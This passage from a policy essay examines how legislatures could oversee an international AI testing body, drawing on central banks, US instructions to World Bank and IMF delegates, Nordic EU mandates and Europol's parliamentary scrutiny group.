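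The draft AI treaty also lets its technical body change the thresholds, but any council member can veto a change. In an emergency, the body's director can change them immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Governments could add a duty to notify national parliaments on the first day, which would give a committee up to four weeks to question its minister before the council decides.

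Scher and colleagues also provide for a review conference every three years. At the estimated rate, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 27 in that time, so these reviews suit the body's aims and voting rules better than its thresholds. A fixed date lets a parliament hold its own inquiry beforehand. The IAEA, by contrast, holds a review only if its members vote for one.

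An expiry date is a stronger tool, since the body ends unless its members act to renew it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But a threat to let a testing body expire would be as hard to believe as a threat to cut its funding.

A narrower clause could apply the end date only to a particular power. For example, the technical body's authority to move thresholds might lapse after five years unless each state renewed it under its own constitution. Similarly, Weiß explains that when EU legislators let the Commission supplement or amend a law, they must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. If members failed to renew the power over AI thresholds, testing would continue, but the limits would become more outdated each year.

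### Setting the aim and choosing the means

Central banks offer a model for dividing such decisions between politicians and experts. In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished goal independence, which lets a central bank choose its own aims, from instrument independence, which lets it choose only the means. They favoured giving central banks instrument independence but not goal independence.

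British law follows this pattern. The Bank of England Act 1998 makes price stability the main objective of monetary policy. At least once a year the Chancellor, the finance minister, defines price stability in a remit and lays it before Parliament. The remit has long set a target of 2% annual consumer price inflation. A committee at the bank then decides what interest rate will meet the target. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write to the Chancellor to explain why.

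This division works partly because the bank does not decide how to measure its own success. The national statistics office calculates inflation, and the remit specifies which price index to use. When the Chancellor switched indexes in 2003, the target also changed, from 2.5% to 2%. If the bank could choose the index, it could meet a target it had been missing by switching indexes instead of changing interest rates.

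An AI testing body would often have to choose its own measure. For example, its mandate might require it to convene governments when a model substantially helps an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The staff could give models a written virology exam and set the threshold at 80%, or they could ask novices to attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model and set the threshold at a doubling of their success rate. A model that scored 85% on the exam but raised the novices' success rate only from 10% to 13% would cross the first threshold but not the second, so the staff's choice of test would determine whether governments met.

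Scientists can say whether the exam or the trial better predicts real danger, but an exam with a low pass mark may raise more false alarms, while a demanding trial may miss more real dangers. Deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger is part of setting the aim, which the central-bank model reserves for politicians.

Writing a test into the treaty would not solve this, because models improve, and a test that nearly all of them pass no longer distinguishes the dangerous ones. It seems more practical for the founding text to describe the harm and indicate which kind of error is worse. The body could then choose its tests, but it would have to publish its reasons and announce any changes early enough for legislators to object.

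The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the technical body much more freedom. The body chooses how to test models, and the results inform decisions on whether to revise the thresholds. The tests it chooses would therefore supply much of the evidence for widening or narrowing its own powers. Member governments might see only a summary of the results.

In November 2026, a House of Commons committee proposed an arrangement close to the central-bank model. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The first of the ten weaknesses the committee found in British safeguards was that they lacked definitions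 of unacceptable harm and risk thresholds. Ministers would have to set these before anyone could judge whether the institute's tests served them. Ministers would still depend on the institute for information about the risks.

### Changes after parliament has consented

Eric Stein, who co-wrote the 1957 article on the IAEA, later argued that the legitimacy an organisation gains from parliamentary approval fades once government delegates run it by themselves. EU trade agreements are a good test of this claim because many set up committees that can change them after the European Parliament has consented.

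The EU's agreement with Canada has a joint committee in which the EU's trade commissioner usually sits opposite a Canadian representative. The committee can amend parts of the agreement, issue binding interpretations, and create or dissolve specialised committees. Most of its decisions bind both sides as soon as it adopts them. The Council, made up of member states' ministers, sets the EU's position beforehand. The European Parliament receives information but has no vote. The Council has let the Commission approve some amendments on the EU's behalf, such as additions to the list of protected regional food names.

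Weiß considers later review a poor substitute for a vote. The European Parliament can question the Commission, hold an inquiry or force it to resign, but the EU can't reverse a joint decision without its partner's agreement. Similarly, if a parliament discovered that its government had agreed to a higher threshold in an AI body, the country couldn't reverse that decision without the other members' agreement.

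These committees' legal powers support Stein's claim, although Weiß mainly documents those powers and says less about how often the committees have used them to make politically important changes. Minor changes, such as a revised list of cheeses, do little to weaken the original consent. Some arrangements also preserve that consent better than others. EU law excludes changes to an agreement's institutions from the shortened procedure, so those go back to Parliament. The IAEA's board approved a model for stricter inspections in 1997, but it applies only in states that have accepted it. Legitimacy seems to fade fastest when the original mandate is vague and delegates can make important changes without a legislature's approval.

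Weiß draws a similar rule from EU law, that the legislature needs more control when a mandate is vaguer or its decisions affect people's lives more. Under this rule, an AI treaty could leave the choice of testing software to delegates, but a power to redefine the thresholds would need closer supervision. Weiß proposes letting members of parliament observe the committees, creating joint assemblies that could suspend or veto new rules, and requiring the European Parliament's consent when a committee's decision would force a change in EU legislation. The EU could write that last requirement into its decision to conclude a trade agreement, without amending its own treaties. Parliament could therefore make the requirement a condition of its consent to the agreement, when it has the most leverage.

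### A testing body without a statute

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the leading testers of frontier models, but Parliament has never passed a law defining its task. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in a speech in Munich. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would gain a team working on criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Even so, a minister had ruled out a focus on one kind of risk without needing a vote. When Dame Chi Onwurah MP asked about the new name a year later, Narayan could give only a second-hand account, because he was appointed after the decision.

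Informality has some advantages. The government can redirect the institute quickly when a new danger appears, and developers may share more with testers who can't penalise them. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the institute had better access to unreleased models than any other body in the world, and that he saw no reason to change its design.

That access depends on the consent of others. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, which announced the committee's report in September 2026, pointed out that developers work with the institute voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported in October that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration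 blocked access for testers outside the United States. A British statute could have made testing a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom, but it could not have bound the American government. A treaty could bind that government if the United States joined it.

The human rights committee asked for a single oversight body with a basis in law and the power to impose sanctions. The government's deadline to reply passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments in the House of Lords to a cybersecurity bill, concerning statutory powers for the institute. The government has promised to consider stronger protections, but in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace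 Institute, a research organisation, objected that the government's October plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. Until Parliament passes a law on the institute's task, a minister can change its priorities again in another speech.

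## Instructing a government's delegate before the governing board votes

A legislature can rarely change an international body's task once the body is running, but it can still tell its own country's delegate what to say and how to vote. The US Congress has long done this at the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, and at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries struggling to meet their foreign payments.

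The IMF is generally exempt from American law, so Congress works through the American member of the IMF's board. *International Monetary Fund* (2001), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the procedure. Congress passes a law ordering the Treasury Secretary to instruct the American executive director, one of 24 on the board. Before the board considers a loan, Treasury staff work out which instructions are relevant to the borrowing country. The director then lobbies other directors and IMF staff, makes a statement to the board and votes.

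An instruction can fail at any of these steps. The president may regard it as unconstitutional, the Treasury may think it irrelevant to the country in question, the director may fail to raise it, and the board may vote the other way. In March 2000, for example, a Treasury official wanted the director to ask the Fund for a report on collective bargaining in Argentina. After objections that the subject was beyond the Fund's expertise, the director never raised it.

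### Congress and the World Bank

*Congress Underestimated* (Daugirdas, 2013) argues that the World Bank is a counterexample to the usual assumption among legal scholars that international organisations strengthen presidents and ministers at the expense of legislatures. Since the 1970s, Congress has given the Bank's American executive director two kinds of instructions. Voting instructions require the director to oppose loans in stated circumstances. For example, a 1977 law requires opposition to loans to governments that engage in gross violations of human rights, unless the loans serve basic human needs. Under negotiating instructions, the director must seek a change in the Bank's policies but can choose the tactics.

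Presidents of both parties have objected to such instructions from Congress, arguing that the Constitution gives them alone the power to conduct diplomacy. Scholars disagree. Among those Daugirdas cites, Louis Henkin considered the instructions highly questionable and thought presidents would usually treat them as exhortation, while Lori Damrosch thought the Justice Department's objections were simply wrong. Courts seldom intervene, but in 1993 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a law directing the government to negotiate agreements protecting sea turtles.

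The most prominent fight came in 2009, when Barack Obama signed a law funding the international lenders but announced that he would not treat its negotiating instructions as binding. Although his own party controlled Congress, the House of Representatives voted 429 to 2 to stop officials from disregarding the law's conditions, and senior Democrats warned that they would withhold further funding.

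Daugirdas found that administrations have generally cast the votes Congress ordered, whether or not they accepted its right to do so. A vote is much easier to check than how hard a director argued in a private conversation, so Congress can enforce a voting instruction more easily than a negotiating one. U.S. Treasury's *May 2025 Voting Records* (2025), for instance, list the American position on each proposal at the development banks, with a reason and a code. The published reasons can be uninformative, however. The Treasury explained its abstention on a $300 million package for transport and trade links in Bhutan with the words "neutral posture".

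A delegate who votes as instructed may still have little influence on the board's decision. Approving a project takes half of the total voting power, and the United States held 15.2% at the Bank's main lending arm in 2013. Two former American directors whom Daugirdas cites thought compulsory votes weakened their position. Robert Holland called the requirements "mind-numbing and influence diminishing". Jan Piercy explained that other directors had little reason to accept American changes to a loan if the United States would vote against it anyway.

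Piercy's point applies to instructions that a borrower or the Bank can't satisfy before the vote. But an instruction to oppose a loan unless something changes gives the borrower or the Bank a reason to make the change, and Congress's most successful environmental instruction was of this type.

### The Pelosi amendment

Ronald Reagan's administration at first showed little interest in the environmental damage that World Bank projects caused. In 1983 a House subcommittee began hearings on the damage. Environmental groups described projects such as Polonoroeste, a road and settlement programme that was speeding up deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon. Robert Kasten, a Republican senator who chaired the subcommittee that handled US funding for the Bank, took up the complaint and pressed the Bank and the Treasury for answers. In March 1985 the Bank suspended payments for Polonoroeste.

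At the end of that year, Congress put environmental instructions into a spending law. The Treasury began to push for reform, and in June 1986 the American director voted against a $500 million loan for Brazil's electricity sector on environmental grounds. The board approved the loan, but a year later the Bank's president, Barber Conable, a former Republican congressman, announced a new environment department. Daugirdas argues that this shift under Reagan shows Congress can change what an administration wants from the Bank as well as how it votes.

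In 1989 Congress adopted an amendment by Representative Nancy Pelosi that forbids American directors at the development banks from voting for a project with significant environmental effects unless the board has had an assessment of those effects for at least 120 days before the vote. Affected people and local organisations must normally have had the assessment or a full summary for the same period. The rule took effect after two years, to give the banks time to prepare.

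The World Bank issued its first directive on environmental assessment in October 1989, two months before the amendment became law, and a stronger one in October 1991, two months before the amendment took effect. The timing suggests that pressure from Congress mattered, but it does not prove that the amendment caused either directive, because the Bank was already reforming and other governments and campaigners also wanted assessments.

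The Pelosi amendment had advantages over an order to oppose particular loans. It applied to every borrower, the Bank could satisfy it by changing its procedure, and the information it produced was also useful to other governments. A parliament could write a similar rule for an AI body, forbidding its delegate to vote for a work programme or a new test method unless the secretariat had published it, with reasons, 120 days earlier. The same delay would be dangerous for a decision about a newly released model, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies.

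Daugirdas also cautions that most of the instructions were riders, provisions attached to large spending bills that the president could hardly veto. That makes riders effective, but few legislators may have examined them, and scholars she cites describe them as tools of well-connected members and lobbyists. The threat to withhold money behind an instruction could also come from a single committee chair, as it did with Kasten. Apparent control by Congress may therefore be control by one senator, which may not count as democratic.

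There is some doubt about how far the case revises older views. Gartner (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, called it an interesting exception to presidential dominance but asked whether anyone had really underestimated Congress. The role of party politics is also unclear. Daugirdas found that whether the president's party controlled Congress made relatively little difference to dealings over the Bank, but Kersting and Kilby (2016), in *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?*, traced earlier statistical findings of American influence to years of divided government.

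The two results are compatible, because influence over the Bank doesn't have to come from Congress. Political scientists had suggested in the 1990s that presidents might use international lenders to get around Congress's wishes on foreign aid, and a president would have more reason to do so when the other party controlled Congress.

### Sixty-seven instructions at the IMF

Congress has given the IMF's American director so many instructions that the Treasury needed a system to keep track of them. GAO counted 60 in its 2001 review. GAO's *Treasury Maintains a Formal Process to Advance U.S. Policies* (2003) listed 67 as of 15 January 2003. The 67 dated from 1945 to 2002, most from the last decade of that period, and they often overlapped, with nine on trade and seven on debt. One instruction was to keep IMF staff salaries in line with those for comparable jobs, and another was to oppose loans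 that would help countries export minerals already in surplus.

Until 1999 the Treasury relied on individual officials to remember which instructions applied. It then created a task force that met every two weeks, and from March 2001 the task force also looked at countries likely to need a loan in the following months. Looking ahead matters because a director who learns of an instruction a week before the vote can only vote, while one with several months' notice can raise the issue while the Fund's staff are still negotiating the loan.

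To find out whether the instructions worked, GAO examined three of them between 1998 and 2000, each in five countries. The first two told the director to promote a policy but did not say how to vote. The third was a directed vote. It required the director to oppose loans to any country without a working system for auditing its military spending and reporting the results to civilians, except loans for basic humanitarian needs.

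| Instruction | Other members' view | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Promote sound banking | Part of the Fund's core task | The Fund pursued it, but GAO could not isolate the American contribution |
| Promote core labour standards | Mostly outside the Fund's task | GAO found no sign that the Fund sought to make them a loan condition |
| Oppose loans without military audits | Relevant to public finances | Four of the five countries came to comply |

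The IMF usually decides by consensus, which makes it hard to credit any policy to one member. GAO's *Treasury Continues to Maintain Its Formal Process to Promote U.S. Policies* (2005) repeated that finding. Banking reform was hard to credit to the United States because nearly everyone agreed on it. The Fund had learned from the financial crises of the 1990s that weak banks can bring down an economy, and it would probably have promoted reform without any order from Congress.

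The military audits offer better evidence of an effect. In 1999 American officials judged that 22 countries failed the test. By November 2000, four of the five that had loan arrangements with the Fund in 1999 had come to comply, compared with one of the 17 that had none and so could not face an American vote against them. The gap is large, but the groups are small and differed in other ways. Countries with IMF loans were already under pressure to open their finances to outsiders, and the Fund had also come to regard hidden military spending as a problem. GAO nevertheless found that Burkina Faso and Rwanda acted after the threat of American opposition. The United States had only about 17% of the votes and could not have blocked their loans alone, but borrowers wanted to avoid a public objection from the Fund's largest member.

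These effects may wear off. The American director at the World Bank routinely opposed loans under several such orders, and an official in the director's office said other governments had stopped taking much notice.

Directed votes also forced American officials to act against their own judgment. The director had to abstain on a payment to Rwanda even though the Treasury knew that the country would soon comply and thought its reforms were going well. Officials had to press for military audits in Indonesia during an economic and political crisis that they considered far more urgent. Other board members began to suspect that the United States raised the issue only because the law required it. The Treasury told GAO that the growing number of instructions could weaken its influence on the matters Congress cared about. The Treasury had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Fund's board members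 had independently made a similar complaint.

An AI body would probably show the same contrast between core and marginal issues. If its members mainly wanted to test whether AI models help people make biological weapons, a parliament that ordered its delegate to demand more of those tests would often get them, but it would not know whether its order had made a difference. A parliament that wanted tests for discrimination might meet the same resistance that labour standards met at the IMF. It would need either a founding mandate that clearly covered discrimination or a long campaign. American officials told GAO that it took several years of pressure to persuade other members to support more openness at the IMF.

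### American practice in 2026

Congress still uses these methods. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* (2026), updated in November, lists legislation on how American representatives should argue and vote, along with funding, required reports and the Senate's power to confirm those representatives. The confirmation power is now largely unused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), the United States had no Senate-confirmed representative at either the World Bank or the IMF as of 10 June. Treasury civil servants were filling the posts and may have had less influence in negotiations. By November the president had still not nominated an executive director for the Bank.

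An acting director can follow instructions as well as a confirmed one, but the Senate has lost its chance to question the person before the appointment. A parliament that wants to instruct its delegate to an AI body would also want to know who that delegate is. If the post goes to whichever official is available, legislators can't judge beforehand whether the delegate understands the tests well enough to defend an instruction when other governments object.

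A recent instruction shows how hard it still is to identify Congress's influence. In 2021 Congress gave American representatives a seven-year instruction to seek a quick end to China's eligibility for loans from the World Bank's main lending arm. The Bank decided in October 2026 to phase out that lending. But the Trump administration also wanted this, and China's income per person had been above the Bank's threshold for discussing an end to loans since 2016. Combined yearly lending to China by the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank had already fallen from $4.3 billion in 2020 to $2 billion in 2025.

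The seven-year limit is sensible whatever its effect on China. Instructions that never expire pile up, as they did at the IMF, and a delegate with dozens of them must choose which to take seriously. An instruction about AI tests would go out of date sooner than one about development loans, so a limit of one or two years would suit it better.

Congress often pairs instructions with a duty to report back. The U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Chairman of the National Advisory Council* (2025) addresses reporting requirements in eight legal provisions. A law of 3 February 2026, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, added an item to that annual report for seven years. The Treasury also reports quarterly on its positions at the IMF. Its *Quarterly Report to Congress on International Monetary Fund Lending* records that the United States abstained in October 2025 on a review of Ecuador's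 loan worth about $600 million, which the board approved.

Reports and hearings can also influence later decisions without a formal order. As the Congressional Research Service's *Multilateral Development Banks* explains, an administration that must return to Congress for money has reason to listen to what members say at hearings.

### Danish and Finnish mandates

American instructions usually remain in force for years and apply to many decisions. In Denmark and Finland, which both backed the September call for an AI institution, parliament instead considers the government's position on a particular European Union proposal and can revise that position as negotiations proceed.

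In Denmark, a minister presents the government's intended position to parliament's European Affairs Committee before an important decision in the EU's Council of ministers. The government may go ahead unless committee members whose parties hold a majority of seats in the full parliament object. If the talks move beyond the agreed position, the minister has to come back for a new mandate. The arrangement rests on political practice, but a minister who ignored it could lose parliament's confidence, which is a real threat because Danish governments often lack a majority.

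Finland's parliament gets involved earlier. Its constitution requires the government to send parliament EU proposals on matters that would otherwise fall within parliament's powers. Specialist committees give their opinions, and the Grand Committee, which handles EU affairs, then states parliament's view. Ministers appear before the Grand Committee ahead of Council meetings. They may depart from parliament's view for compelling reasons but must explain why afterwards.

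The political scientists Katrin Auel, Olivier Rozenberg and Angela Tacea scored national parliaments' formal strength in EU affairs on their access to information, their committees and other resources, and their rights to influence or oversee the government. Finland's parliament scored highest, and Denmark's was also among the stronger ones. The scores measure a parliament's means of controlling its own government, not how often the Council adopts what that parliament wanted. On most EU laws, other governments can outvote a Danish or Finnish minister.

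Neither system would automatically cover an AI body outside the EU. In both countries, other committees handle foreign policy, under different rules on consultation. If the EU joined the body, the Council might set the EU's position first, as it does for trade committees. The Danish committee could then instruct its minister before the Council meeting, but the instruction would have to pass through two negotiations, one in the Council and one on the body's governing board, before it reached the secretariat.

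These parliaments can handle detailed mandates because EU proposals usually take months or years and come with published texts. An AI body could allow similar time and publish similar texts for its yearly work programme. A committee could hardly discuss an urgent test with secret results in the same detail.

### Insurance standards

The World Bank and the IMF lend money, so a delegate can threaten to oppose something a country wants. An AI body that set standards would more closely resemble the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which brings together the authorities that oversee insurers. The association's standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them, but they create pressure to conform.

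In 2018 Congress set conditions on American support for any final international standard on how much capital insurers must hold against losses. Under Section 211 of the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Insurance Office must first study the standard's effect on American consumers and markets. They must consult the association of state insurance regulators, invite public comment, submit the study to GAO for review and report the results to Congress. The law also provides for regular reports and testimony on the international talks.

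Officials can still back a standard that Congress dislikes, but the law requires them to tell Congress about its domestic effects first, which gives opponents time to organise and supporters time to respond. The international association adopted its capital standard in December 2024 and accepted that an alternative American calculation could produce comparable results. That outcome suited the United States, but it can't be attributed entirely to the 2018 law, because American officials had been pressing for the alternative before the law passed.

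A parliament could require the same kind of study before its delegate supports an international test method for frontier models. The study might estimate how many dangerous models the method would miss and how many harmless ones it would delay, and list the national laws that would have to change. This requirement would suit standards that the body revises every year or two, but would be less useful for thresholds that need to change within weeks. A developer could also use a long consultation to postpone a test it disliked.

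### When instructions collide

Instructions that work for one parliament can prevent a board from reaching decisions if many parliaments give them. Suppose an AI body has 30 member states and needs the votes of two thirds of them, or 20, to adopt a work programme. If 11 parliaments require their delegates to oppose a programme, at most 19 delegates can support it, and it fails.

Whether those 11 can block every possible programme depends on what their parliaments have demanded. The invented testing body from earlier has 120 tester-months a year, but testing all twelve new models for all four risks would take 324. If 11 parliaments order their delegates to reject anything less than full testing, the board can't adopt any programme that the body could carry out.

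Demands that conflict only with each other are less destructive. Suppose one group of delegates must insist on loss-of-control tests for ten models, which take 80 tester-months, and another group must insist on biological tests for six models, which take 60. The body can't do both. The table shows what happens if all the other delegates would accept any programme.

| Delegates under instructions | Their demands | Most votes a feasible programme can get | Outcome |
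|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | All models tested for all four risks | 19 | Blocked |
| 6 and 5 | Ten loss-of-control tests; six biological tests | 25 | Adopted over 5 objections |
| 11 and 11 | Ten loss-of-control tests; six biological tests | 19 | Blocked |
| 11 and 11, the first group with a fallback | Seven loss-of-control tests; six biological tests | 30 | Adopted |

The board can satisfy the larger group and outvote the smaller when the groups have six and five members, but with two groups of 11, satisfying only one leaves the programme one vote short. Meeting both demands would exceed the budget by 20 tester-months, so one or both groups must give up at least that much in total. If the first group's parliaments let their delegates settle for seven tests instead of ten, that frees 24 tester-months and the programme fits the budget.

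That deal uses 116 of the 120 tester-months, leaving too few for even one test of whether an AI system helps with cyberattacks. The two groups have 22 votes between them, enough to adopt the deal even if the other eight members object. Flexible mandates can therefore end a deadlock while neglecting risks that no parliament mentioned in its instructions. A committee that cares about several risks should say how it would trade one off against another, as well as which matters most to it.

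The effect of an instruction also depends on the voting rule. The Treasury interprets an order to "oppose" an IMF loan as permitting either a vote against it or an abstention. If the AI board needed two thirds of all members to adopt a programme, 11 abstentions would defeat it just as 11 votes against would. If it needed two thirds of the votes cast, the other 19 delegates could still adopt the programme. A parliament that wants to block a programme therefore has to require a vote against it, but should allow abstention if it only wants to register disapproval.

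Flexibility can weaken a delegate's bargaining position. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that negotiators can gain from limits on what they may concede, because the other side then knows that they can't give way. A delegate whose parliament will accept no fewer than ten tests may get ten. This works best when only one side is bound in this way. If the others learn that the delegate can settle for seven, they have little reason to offer more. Finland's Grand Committee normally meets in private, which makes it easier to discuss such fallback positions. But voters then can't see the whole mandate when it is given, so the committee would need to publish it after the vote for anyone to judge whether the minister kept to it.

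A workable mandate might require the delegate to ask the AI board for ten loss-of-control tests, accept seven if biological testing needs the time, and call the committee before accepting fewer. The committee would need to be able to answer during the meeting. Otherwise, it could let the delegate decide and require an explanation within a fortnight, as long as the board could still change the programme. The committee should also know what happens if the board adopts no programme. If the founding agreement lets the previous year's programme continue, blocking a flawed new plan would keep last year's tests in place.

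## Consulting legislators on the work programme

A parliament that instructs its minister influences an international body's work programme through its country's one seat on the board. Consultation lets legislators from many countries comment directly to the body. Europol, the European Union's police agency, must consult these legislators on part of its work programme before its board adopts it. Europol analyses information for national police forces and supports their investigations. It divides its analysts' time between drug trafficking, terrorism, cybercrime and other threats, much as an AI testing body would divide its testers' time between risks.

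### Europol's scrutiny group

The EU treaties task the European Parliament and the national parliaments with scrutinising Europol together. The parliaments do this through a Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, which first met in October 2017. According to the European Parliament's *Europol Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group*, no other EU agency has quite this form of parliamentary oversight.

The rules of the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group on Europol (2021) allow each national parliament up to four members and the European Parliament up to 16. With 27 member states, the group could have 124 members. It meets twice a year, and about 70 legislators came to each meeting in 2025, as the Swedish delegation reported in Riksdagen's *Redogörelse för verksamheten inom den gemensamma parlamentariska kontrollgruppen för Europol* (2026).

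The group can summon Europol's director and the chair of its management board, request documents and submit written questions, which Europol usually answers within six weeks. It also sends two non-voting observers to two board meetings a year, but only one of them may address the board. The board's chair told the group in 2019 that the board met four times a year, so the observers would have missed about half of its meetings.

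Europol must consult the group on its multiannual programming, the part of the programme that sets priorities and resources for three years. The group's comments do not bind the board, but if the board decides not to take up a point the group raised, Europol must give detailed reasons.

### One programme from draft to adoption

The board, which includes the member governments and the European Commission, endorsed the draft programme for 2026–2028 on 27 January 2025. EU agencies must send out their drafts by the end of January so that the EU institutions can use them when negotiating the next year's budget.

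| Date | Step | Days since endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Board endorses the draft | 0 |
| 23–24 February 2025 | Scrutiny group meets in Warsaw | 27 |
| 3–4 November 2025 | Director presents the draft to the group in Brussels | 280 |
| 9 December 2025 | Board adopts the programme | 316 |
| 1 January 2026 | First year of the programme begins | 339 |
| 4–5 February 2026 | Group meets in Nicosia | 373 |

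The Warsaw meeting offered the best chance to comment early. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, mentioned the new programme in her update there, according to *Europol's work and developments in European security* (2025). The Swedish delegation's long account of the meeting covers drug trafficking, facial recognition and Europol's need for more staff but does not mention the programme.

The November agenda included a presentation of the draft and Europol's response to written comments. The draft that the Danish parliament filed with its invitation to that meeting (Europol, 2025) was still the January version. Sweden's delegation had sent no comments on it. The Dutch account, Staten-Generaal's *Verslag van een interparlementaire conferentie* (2025), lists the response to written comments in a heading but does not describe any comments or replies.

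De Bolle presented the draft in the same session as a review of Europol's work since February. Members then asked about topics including migrant smuggling, drones and illegal fireworks. A Swedish member asked about online networks that encourage children to hurt themselves or others, and learned what Europol was doing about them. The questions were reasonable, but they were more about Europol's current work than about how it should balance its priorities over the next three years.

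By then, 280 of the 316 days between endorsement and adoption had passed. The remaining five weeks were perhaps enough to add a paragraph, but hardly enough to move staff from one kind of crime to another, especially as the budget talks had been going on all year.

The six main priorities in the final programme, such as making Europol the EU's hub for criminal information, were older still. They came from a strategy that the board had endorsed in June 2023.

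The consultation also left out most of the detail. The draft (Europol, 2025) contained about five pages of multiannual programme, followed by forecasts of money and staff and several annexes, but not the 2026 work programme. In the final version (Europol, 2025), the multiannual part is again about five pages long, and the 2026 work programme is 77 pages long. The law entitles the group to receive the yearly programme but requires consultation only on the multiannual part.

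Comments made in November 2025 came late for the programme under debate but were better timed for the next one. The board was also due to discuss a draft programme for 2027–2029 at its December meeting, to which it had invited the group's co-chairs. To use this opening, legislators would have had to say what they wanted from the next programme, not just comment on the current draft.

A national parliament can also act before the joint group does. In January 2025, the month the board endorsed the draft, the Swedish delegation invited Sweden's representative on the board to explain the issues before it. The delegation found the visit so useful that it recommended repeating it every year. The delegation's aim was to learn, but a committee could also use such a meeting to tell the representative what it wanted in the draft.

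### How much influence the group has had

The programme changed between January and December, for reasons that are mostly easy to trace. The final version was to incorporate new EU security strategies once they existed, according to the January draft, and it refers to the one the Commission published in April. It also includes the expansion of Europol's migrant smuggling centre, which a new EU law required. The published text even mentions that law's adoption on 16 December, a week after the board voted on the programme.

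Legislators shaped that change as lawmakers, when the European Parliament and the Council negotiated the law, which came with 50 more staff and about €50 million until 2027. Neither the Swedish nor the Dutch account credits a comment from the scrutiny group with changing the programme, and the European Parliament's *The 17th meeting of the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group (JPSG) on Europol* does not mention the draft at all. Europol may have adjusted the text in anticipation of legislators' comments, but outsiders would not know. Busy legislators have little reason to spend a week on written comments if they cannot see the effect.

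The record of an earlier round is similarly thin. In September 2019, legislators from 36 parliaments and chambers attended the meeting on the 2020–2022 draft, but only the German Bundestag and the parliament of Cyprus had sent written comments. The Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group on Europol's *Summary conclusions by the Co-Chairs* (2019) notes that De Bolle responded to the two parliaments, but does not record what they had asked for or whether the draft changed. It gives more detail on the budget. The Commission had proposed €33 million less and 52 fewer posts for 2020 than the board wanted, and De Bolle warned that Europol would have to reorder its activities if the budget fell short.

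The duty to give reasons should make comments easier to trace, but the group has done little to trigger it. The group may adopt conclusions, including non-binding recommendations to Europol, but has never done so. Without an agreed text, it's unclear which points came from the group and which from a single member.

The Swedish delegation wants to keep it that way. Conclusions require consensus, and the delegation fears that members would spend their meetings negotiating a text instead of questioning Europol. Its worry is understandable, because the group spent much of the previous parliamentary term discussing its own rules. It then took until December 2025 to get an advisory forum on fundamental rights started, although the law providing for the forum took effect in June 2022.

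Europol must consult the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority, before some new uses of personal data. A Europol deputy director told the November meeting that the agency had carried out 87% of the supervisor's 237 recommendations. Nobody could work out such a figure for the scrutiny group's comments. Europol could fix this without consensus among the delegations by numbering each one's comments, publishing a reply to each comment and pointing to any passage that changed.

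Assessments of the group disagree partly because they focus on different things. The Swedish delegation thinks the group's meetings have improved since 2023 and now concentrate more on scrutiny. Wannes Bellaert, a researcher at Ghent University, looks at the group's legal setting. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a new legal framework for Europol. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) argues that the agency needs a larger operational role. Bellaert (2026) objects in *With greater power comes no extra accountability* that the plan extends Europol's powers without repairing the weaknesses in its accountability. The group's meetings can improve while its powers remain weak, and neither assessment establishes that consultation has changed a work programme.

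Europol's leadership seems to see the limits. At the Nicosia meeting, deputy director Jürgen Ebner reminded members that they could influence the new law and Europol's budget. National legislators could do so mainly through their governments, and members of the European Parliament directly. The Dutch account of the meeting, the Staten-Generaal's *Verslag van een interparlementaire conferentie* (2026), also records his complaint that 115 Europol staff already work full time on governance and oversight. One member asked for information that would suit legislators better without adding to the agency's reporting work.

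Meeting time is also short. The Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group on Europol (2026) scheduled two hours at its Nicosia meeting for Europol's recent activities, its work on the war in Ukraine and its replies to written comments. Shared equally among 70 members, two hours would have given each about 1.7 minutes, even if nobody from Europol had spoken.

### Approving the outline first

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, gives governments much more control over its work at the beginning. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts to draft the outline of a report at a scoping meeting. Member governments then discuss the outline and approve it by consensus. The panel selects the scientists who will write the report only after this approval.

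For the panel's sixth assessment, experts drafted the outlines in Addis Ababa in May 2017 and governments approved them in Montreal that September. The first of the three main reports appeared in August 2021. The outlines fixed the chapters, but the topics listed under each were only indicative, so the authors could cover later events. They discussed, for example, how COVID-19 restrictions had affected emissions.

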